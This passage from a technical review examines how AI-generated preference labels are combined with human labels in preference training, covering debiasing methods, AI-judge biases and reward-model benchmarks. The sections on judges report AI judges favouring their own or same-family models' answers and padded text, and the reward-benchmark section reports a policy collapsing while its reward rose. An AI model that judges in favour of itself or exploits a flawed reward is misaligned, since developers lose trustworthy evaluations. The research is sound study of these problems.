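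But these tests didn't include a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with true labels. Such a policy might have matched or beaten the debiased one. When 40% of the bad labels are random flips of the true ones, full correction gives a gradient at the start of training with at least 1.6 times the variance of one computed from human labels alone. The tests show that debiasing is much better than treating bad labels as good ones, but not that the bad labels were worth including.

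The weak-labeller test has more realistic errors, because a small model's mistakes probably follow patterns. However, Qwen3-30B both supplied the "human" labels and judged the finished policies. It would naturally favour a policy that had learned its preferences, so the 6.8-point gain is evidence that the method can recover one model's preferences from another's labels.

Xia and colleagues also built a debiased form of IPO, in which the policy keeps generating new answers during training. In one summary test, Qwen3-30B was the AI labeller and gpt-oss-20b stood in for people; the two agreed 78% of the time. The pooled policy won 77.6% of comparisons with reference answers, and the debiased one won 79.0%. Also giving the human labels extra weight helped more than the debiasing had, raising the win rate to 82.4%, against 84.3% with all true labels. When the policies generated answers with more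 randomness, an offline form of IPO without debiasing beat both, at 74.6% against 67.8% and 73.1%.

### Keeping some of the bias

Debiased DPO removes the bias on average and accepts whatever noise results. In September 2026, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, proposed leaving some bias in when removing it would add too much noise. At each training step, they compute three average gradients: $g_H$ from human labels on $n$ pairs, $g_A$ from AI labels on the same pairs, and $g_U$ from AI labels on $N$ other pairs. They combine them as

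$$\hat g=a\,g_H+b\,g_U+(1-a-b)\,g_A$$

A share $1-a$ of the AI labeller's bias remains, and $b$ affects only the noise. Pooling sets $a$ to $n/(n+N)$ and $b$ to $N/(n+N)$. Full correction sets both to 1.

To choose $a$, Frankel and colleagues minimise the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimated gradient and the one that unlimited human labels would give. When AI labels are plentiful and $b$ has its best value, the error is

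$$(1-a)^2B^2+a^2\,\frac{S}{n}$$

The first term is the remaining bias and the second is noise. $B$ is the size of the AI labeller's bias, measured as the distance between the average gradients that AI and human labels produce. $S$ is the part of the variation in human-label gradients from pair to pair that the AI labels can't predict:

$$S=\sigma^2-\frac{C^2}{\sigma_f^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient from a single human-labelled pair, $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance with the AI's label, and $C$ is the covariance of the two gradients on the same pair. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the optimal weight:

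$$a^*=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

A larger bias or more human labels raises the weight on human labels. More noise in the human-label gradient lowers it.

Suppose there are 1,000 human labels and 99,000 AI labels, with $B^2=0.01$ and $S=1$. For simplicity, assume also that the human and AI gradients vary independently from pair to pair, so $C=0$, and that both have variance 1. Then $S/n=0.001$ and $a^*=0.01/0.011\approx0.91$.

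| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Squared bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 0 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 |
| Pooled | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.00001 | 0.0098 |
| Full correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Human labels only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Optimal weight | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 |

Adding 1,000 human labels to the pool reduces the error by only 2%, while discarding the AI labels reduces it by 90%. Full correction gives twice the error of using human labels alone, because these AI labels carry no information about how individual human judgements vary. A competent AI labeller would have a positive $C$, which would help the corrected methods.

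These figures are errors in a gradient estimate, not win rates, so a drop from 0.0010 to 0.0009 might make no noticeable difference in the finished model.

The formula also shows when human labels are too few to correct anything. However many AI labels a developer buys, using them alone leaves an error of about $B^2$. The best unbiased method, with $a=1$, leaves $S/n$. The two are equal when

$$n=\frac{S}{B^2}=\frac{1}{0.01}=100$$

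With fewer than 100 human labels, AI labels alone beat the best unbiased correction. At exactly 100, weighting the two equally is optimal and gives an error of 0.005, half that of either alone. The reduction in error relative to the better of the two is largest at this point, and falls to about 9% with 10 or 1,000 human labels.

In practice, $n$ is the number of human-labelled pairs in one training batch, perhaps a few dozen. With $n$ this small, the formula gives more weight to AI labels. But over thousands of steps, noise from different batches partly cancels out while bias remains, so the best weight for one step could leave too much bias in the finished model. Frankel and colleagues recognise that some bias persists and offer a variant that gradually removes it.

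A developer also cannot know $B$ and $S$ beforehand. For reward models and DPO, the method starts with a guess and adjusts $a$ and $b$ after every step, using the human-labelled pairs in the batch. It splits these pairs into halves and compares the two, because random noise would count as bias in an estimate based on a single batch. This adds only one more backward pass, the computation that produces a gradient, over the human-labelled pairs.

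### How ABC-Align performed

Frankel and colleagues first tested ABC-Align on artificial data with 50 "human" labels and 5,000 AI labels, where they could set the AI labeller's bias. When the bias was small, the method nearly matched training on AI labels alone and beat the unbiased methods. As the bias grew, ABC-Align gave more weight to the human labels.

They then trained reward models on Skywork's preference data, updating only the final layer, which produces the score. They treated 1%, 5% or 10% of the original labels as human and flipped some of the others at random. In the hardest case, with 1% "human" labels and 20% flips, reward models trained with ABC-Align ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 64% for those trained on human labels alone and 70% for those trained with PP-SSL, an unbiased method that fixes $a$ at 1 and tunes $b$.

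DPO training updated all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with 10% of the AI labels flipped. The figures show how often the policy's implied reward ranked held-out pairs correctly.

| Share of "human" labels | "Human" labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| 10% | 66% | 68% | 71% | not stated |
| 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

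Pooling beat the smaller "human" set alone at every share here, which fits the earlier point about random errors. If only 10% of labels are wrong and the errors are random, the extra data helps.

GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, so the "human" labels in this test came from an AI. Skywork's preference data also includes AI-labelled collections. In a final experiment on school maths problems, an automatic answer check replaced human labels on some problems, and a noisy reward model scored the rest. With the check on 5% of the training problems, ABC-Align reached 72.1% accuracy on the test problems, 1.5 to 2 points more than PP-SSL. These tests measure how well the method combines a trusted signal with a worse one, not how well it captures human preferences. Nobody compared the text that the DPO policies generated.

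One test did use labellers with systematic errors. Frankel and colleagues labelled the Skywork pairs with small reward models, whose disagreements with the original labels depended on features such as length and formatting. The researchers kept 5% of the original labels.

| AI labeller | Agreement | "Human" labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
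| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling human and AI labels helped with the two better AI labellers and hurt with the two worse ones. The theory predicts this, because pooling keeps almost all of the AI labeller's bias.

ABC-Align's result in the last row is harder to explain. An untrained scorer agrees with the original labels no more often than chance, so its labels should contain nothing useful. As expected, PP-SSL only matched human labels alone, but ABC-Align beat them by 5 points. With 2,000 held-out pairs, the margin of error on each score is about 2 points, so the choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Mixing in meaningless labels may have kept the reward model from overfitting its few "human" labels. If so, part of ABC-Align's advantage in the other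 rows may also come from this effect rather than from information in the AI labels.

A simpler method, pooling the labels with a fixed weight on each source, did almost as well. Frankel and colleagues tested such mixtures, which set $b$ to $1-a$, with 5% "human" labels and 10% random flips. The best gave the "human" labels about 20% of the weight and reached 69% accuracy, against 68% for ABC-Align's automatic adjustment and 67% for the best fixed version of the unbiased method. Plain pooling would have given the "human" labels 5% of the weight, so in the best mixture each one counted nearly five times as much as an AI label. Xu and colleagues found a similar benefit in RLTHF when they repeated each human label four times.

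To improve on plain pooling, a developer could therefore start by trying a few weights and checking each resulting model on held-out human labels. The best weight depends on the number of labels and the AI labeller's bias, so a value from these experiments may not suit another dataset.

### How many human labels a correction can save

There is a mathematical limit on how far unbiased methods can stretch human labels, at least in evaluation. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, considered a developer who wants to know a new model's true score and has a few reliable labels and any number of verdicts from an AI judge. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, the AI verdicts can stretch each reliable label by at most a factor of

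$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

They then proved that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case the factor is at most 2, so an evaluation that needs 1,000 human labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with one, even if the AI verdicts were free.

High agreement doesn't solve this problem. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a judge that approves every answer agrees with the truth 95% of the time but gives no information about which answers are wrong.

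The limit applies when verdicts are success or failure, estimates are right on average, and reliable labels are collected on a random sample. The judge must also be no better at judging than the model is at the task. The saving can be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, a chatbot test, savings above a factor of 2 were rare and occurred only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

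This limit applies to measuring a model's score, not to training a model, though Frankel and colleagues cite it as a reason to abandon unbiased methods. Its condition also doesn't carry over well to preference pairs. If the two answers appear in random order, each position wins half the time, so the "score" is 50%, and any useful labeller agrees with people more often than that.

The general formula is a better guide. For balanced preference labels, it allows a factor of 2 saving in human labels only when the AI agrees with people more than about 85% of the time. At the 68% to 78% agreement that Gemini 3 Flash and PaLM 2 Large reached on different datasets, the best unbiased correction would save between 13% and 31% of the human labels. These figures apply to estimating an average, and training may differ. ABC-Align can save more by keeping some bias, but a developer needs human labels to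 measure that bias.

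## What the scores measure

Every comparison of human and AI labels produces a score, such as a win rate from an AI judge or the accuracy of a reward model. If the AI-label arm scores 60% and the human-label arm 55%, the AI labels may be better, or the judge may favour the same kinds of answers as the AI labeller. The test may also be a poor measure of how good the finished policy is, or the gain may come from the answers in the pairs rather than from who labelled them. Where human labels serve as the standard, they may be wrong.

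### Judges that share the labeller's tastes

Of these preferences, the one for longer answers is the easiest to measure. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, AI judges had a length bias of 17.3%, compared with 12.9% for people. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, isolates the bias better by using pairs that annotators had called a tie. When a judge picked a winner in these pairs, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. The bias also varies widely between judges. GPT-4o-mini favoured long answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen 2.5 7B favoured them slightly less than people did.

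A bias of this size can decide a comparison. Suppose two policies write equally good answers to 30% of prompts and each win half of the other 70%, but one always writes longer answers. If the judge picks the longer answer in 68.7% of the equal pairs, the wordier policy wins 55.6% of all comparisons, even though the two policies are equally good.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including several released in 2026. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was never above 0.011. But that measure covers all pairs and doesn't hold quality fixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) holds quality fixed by padding answers with filler. Three judges preferred the padded version, scoring between +0.24 and +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference, while Claude scored −0.12. All four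 usually preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut short, so a judge can recognise quality and still prefer padding. The bias evidently depends on the judge, so a developer has to test for it.

Judges also favour their own writing, which is harder to measure because a model's own answer may be the best one. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers with authorship hidden. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it. All eight judges favoured their own answers, with or without a scoring rubric. In longer consultations with a simulated patient, the gap was between 0.53 and 0.62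 positions.

AI judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open models and never showed a judge its own answers. A family's answers still got 6.7 points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. That is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard with an AI judge. Familiarity seems to be part of the cause. Each token was about twice as predictable to judges in text from their own family as in text from other families, and controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%.

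Some earlier reports of self-preference were probably exaggerated. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was the worse of the two, then replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model. On one set of everyday instructions, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own worse answers a 37.6% chance of winning, only 4.9 points more than it gave other models' worse answers. Across all their tests, judges' general difficulty with hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

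That criticism applies less to the medical study. A judge that ranks answers partly at random tends to place strong answers too low and weak ones too high. If randomness were the whole explanation, the models with the strongest answers would have ranked their own answers lower than the other judges did, but none did.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that it has never seen, because a related model produced the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this problem its name. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts, trained one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and had both larger models judge the two copies against each other. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $\bar W_i$ be the average of the win rates the two judges give that student. The leakage score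 is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. If Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above that student's average, the score is 20%.

| Link between the judge and the training data | How the student trained | Leakage score |
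|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote the answers | SFT | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote new ones | SFT | 22.3% |
| Judge is from the same series as the writer | SFT | 8.9% |
| Judge is from an older series in the same family | SFT | 2.8% |
| Judge only labelled the pairs | DPO | 5.2% |

The last row, where the related model supplied only the preferences, is the most relevant to comparing labels. Leakage there was less than a quarter of what it was when the student imitated the related model's answers. But with both win rates near 50%, a score of 5.2% still means that the two judges' win rates for the same student differ by about 5 points. A model trained on human labels doesn't get this advantage, so a small lead for AI labels could disappear under an unrelated judge. These results are for one small student model and one pair of judges. With a different pair, GPT-4o and Llama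 3.3, SFT produced almost no leakage.

Asking the judge to be fair did not help. Li and colleagues found that judges could rarely pick out their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier could tell three students apart 82% of the time. Much of the signal is in the style of the answers. When another model rewrote them to remove that style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Li and colleagues also tried five remedies on a separate set of human-labelled pairs. The best used held-out data to measure the judge's bias and adjust its verdicts, which cut their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

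### Reward-model benchmarks and finished policies

Many studies avoid AI judges by testing the reward model instead of the policy, usually on pairs with a known right answer. A better score on such a test doesn't guarantee a better policy, as Lee and colleagues' results suggested.

RewardBench, the best-known benchmark, doesn't predict scores on other benchmarks well. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper, Liu and colleagues tested 31 leading open reward models and found that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently do better elsewhere than those scoring about 80. One 27-billion-parameter model scored 95.0 on RewardBench and averaged 67.0 on six other tests. Skywork's smallest new model, with only 0.6 billion parameters, scored 85.2 on RewardBench but averaged 68.6 on the same six. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so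 much of the apparent progress came from variations on one approach.

Those other tests also measure how well a reward model ranks fixed pairs. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, went further by using reward models to train policies. They chose two that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. They used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed.

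On HelpSteer3, the two reward models often reached the right verdict for unsound reasons. This happened in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In one of the paper's examples, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the better answer is sympathetic while the worse one is clinical. A reward model may choose the sympathetic answer because it has bullet points. The benchmark counts that choice as correct, but a policy trained on such verdicts will learn to write bullet points.

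Training a reward model only to get verdicts right can make its reasons less sound. When Lai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding sound reasons as well raised accuracy to 76.3%, lowered the share of unsound reasons to 29.2%, and led to better policies. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also judged whether other models' reasons matched them, so these rates partly measure resemblance to Gemini. Gemini's own rate of 5.6%, the lowest of any model tested, is therefore not a reliable measure of how sound its reasons are. The collapse of the policy doesn't depend on Gemini's judgments of the reasons, but the evidence for it is a single pair of training runs.

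Better benchmarks may predict policy quality more accurately. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes weighting a reward model's mistakes by how much harm they do in training. The weighted score usually predicts policy quality better than plain accuracy does, though the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' criteria, and reports that its scores track policy quality much more closely than those of other benchmarks.

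Several of the results that favour human labels come from reward-model tests, including NVIDIA's with HelpSteer3 and Skywork's on human guidance. The advantage may be real, but nobody knows how much of it would remain after policy training.

### Better answers or better labels

A policy can learn from the answers in a preference pair, whoever labelled them. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that this explained much of RLAIF's success at the time. Popular recipes first trained a model to imitate GPT-3.5 and then used preferences from the stronger GPT-4, so the second step might have been making up for the weak examples in the first.

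The researchers tested this on about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT. In the RLAIF arm, a base model was first trained with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 chose between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the new SFT model, and DPO then trained the SFT model on these choices. In the other arm, the base model was trained with SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference training. GPT-4 then compared every trained model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude in GPT-4's place.

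For most base models, RLAIF raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 did as well as RLAIF or better for every base model tested. When RLAIF also started from GPT-4's answers, the preference step added little or nothing. Developers could therefore have gotten most of the gain they had credited to AI feedback by imitating better answers.

A toy model in the paper suggests why. It has 100 possible answers, and the teacher's answers are typically better than 80% of them, while the student's are better than 40%. Feedback on the student's own answers can only reinforce answers it already gives, so the student improves but stays well below the teacher. Imitating the teacher brings the student to the teacher's level. The preference step can outperform imitation only if the pairs include answers better than the teacher's usual ones.

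GPT-4 may have favoured the imitation arm in Sharma and colleagues' evaluation, although they thought the evaluation favoured RLAIF because GPT-4 was both labeller and judge and used the same prompt for both. In later work on preference leakage, a judge's bias towards a model that imitated its answers was more than four times its bias towards one trained on its preferences. An unrelated judge might therefore have found a smaller advantage for imitation, or none.

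Olmo 3 later showed the opposite pattern, where DPO on a stronger model's answers helped and imitating them hurt. Both results fit the toy model. Imitation helps a policy that is much weaker than its teacher, as the base models of 2024 were compared with GPT-4, but stops helping once the policy has trained on better examples.

Neither experiment had an arm with human labels. Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback, because people find judging easier than writing, so their preferences can add something that their written examples lack. A strong language model can write an answer as easily as judge one, and writing often takes less compute because a comparison requires reading two answers.

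The same doubt applies to Tülu 3's regeneration test and the fixed-budget study by Banerjee and colleagues, where the answers changed along with the labels. In the budget study, testing each policy after SFT and again after DPO would show how much the preference data added.

### Noise in the human labels

Reward-model tests and agreement rates usually treat a human label as the right answer, but people often disagree about which answer is better. Anthropic's annotators agreed on 63% of its helpfulness comparisons, according to Banerjee and colleagues, and OpenAI reported 73% to 77% agreement for its Reddit summaries. In the study of model families, two language researchers agreed on 66.5% of 400 pairs, with ties allowed.

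Suppose each pair has one right answer and each annotator finds it with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$A=a^2+(1-a)^2$$

An agreement rate of 63% then implies that each annotator is right about 75% of the time. If a perfect AI labeller were tested against one annotator's labels, it would score only 75%, because it would disagree with every mistake. Noise also shrinks the differences between labellers by a factor of $2a-1$:

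| Agreement between two annotators | Highest score a perfect labeller can expect | A true 10-point gap appears as |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 5.1 points |
| 73% | 84% | 6.8 points |
| 77% | 87% | 7.3 points |

Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many pairs. Collecting several labels per pair also helps. If three annotators are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right about 85% of the time. NVIDIA relies on this when it collects at least three judgements.

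Human raters who judge finished policies add the same kind of noise. If one policy gives the better answer to 60% of prompts, raters who are right 75% of the time will prefer that policy in only 55% of comparisons. Noise therefore makes ties more likely, including the one between RLAIF and RLHF.

Mistakes that annotators share can put a worse labeller ahead of a better one, whereas random mistakes leave the better one ahead on average. Banerjee and colleagues cite work by Hosking and colleagues showing that an assertive style sways annotators. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs, and 200 of them set a confident wrong answer against a hesitant right one. Annotators choose the confident answer in 120 of those and get the other 800 pairs right. A labeller that always picks the right answer matches the annotators on 880 pairs. One that picks the confident answer in all 200, and the right answer in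 the rest, matches them on 920 because it repeats their mistakes. High agreement between annotators would not reveal the problem, since a shared bias raises agreement.

Norman and colleagues show that matching people's preferences and spotting correct answers are different skills. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with expert preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which measures whether judges pick the objectively correct answer. People, like AI judges, favor longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, Hindi-speaking annotators chose the longer answer as more relevant 85.6% of the time.

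Not all of this is error. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to measure. A worried user who prefers a warm answer and another user who prefers a blunt one can both be right. In such cases no single label is correct, and the ceiling in the table reflects real differences between people. One person's preference can also depend on how the question is asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that scoring two answers separately and choosing between them gave conflicting results in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI.

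Raw agreement can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. With two equally common outcomes, that correction alone would lower the figure to 0.70. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, which the 84.9% leaves out.

Banerjee and colleagues checked their AI judge against two of the authors. The two authors agreed with each other on 80% of helpfulness comparisons (kappa 0.58) but only 60% of summary comparisons (kappa 0.21). On summaries, the judge agreed with one author 78% of the time and the other 66%, more often than they agreed with each other. With only 50 comparisons per task, the margin of error on the 60% is about 14 points. The check is therefore too small to show whether the judge is reliable on summaries, the task on which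 human data never caught up with synthetic data.

### Which studies are exposed to which problem

In the table, "judge's tastes" covers length bias, self-preference and preference leakage. "Benchmark validity" means that the study tested a reward model or its rankings without comparing finished policies. "Answers" means that the arms differed in the text of the pairs as well as the labels. "Human noise" means that the result depends on human labels or raters being right.

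| Study | Evaluator | Held fixed between arms | Problems that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, RLAIF against RLHF | Human raters | Prompts, answers, training algorithm | Human noise |
| Lambert and colleagues, Tülu 3 regeneration test | Set of benchmarks | Prompts | Answers |
| Wang, Zeng and colleagues, HelpSteer3 reward models | Reward-model benchmarks | Starting model | Benchmark validity, answers |
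| Liu and colleagues, Skywork one-round ablation | Reward-model benchmarks | Pool of pairs, seed data | Benchmark validity, human noise |
| Xu and colleagues, RLTHF | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompts, answers, training algorithm | Judge's tastes |
| Banerjee and colleagues, fixed budget | gpt-oss-20b | Budget, base models, training settings | Judge's tastes, answers, human noise |
| Xia and colleagues, weak-labeller test | Qwen3-30B, which also replaced the human labellers | Prompts, answers | Judge's tastes |
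| Driss and colleagues, relabelled Arena votes | Held-out human preferences | Source of the pairs | Benchmark validity, human noise |
| Sharma and colleagues, imitation against AI feedback | GPT-4 or Claude, which also labelled the pairs | Prompts, base models | Judge's tastes |
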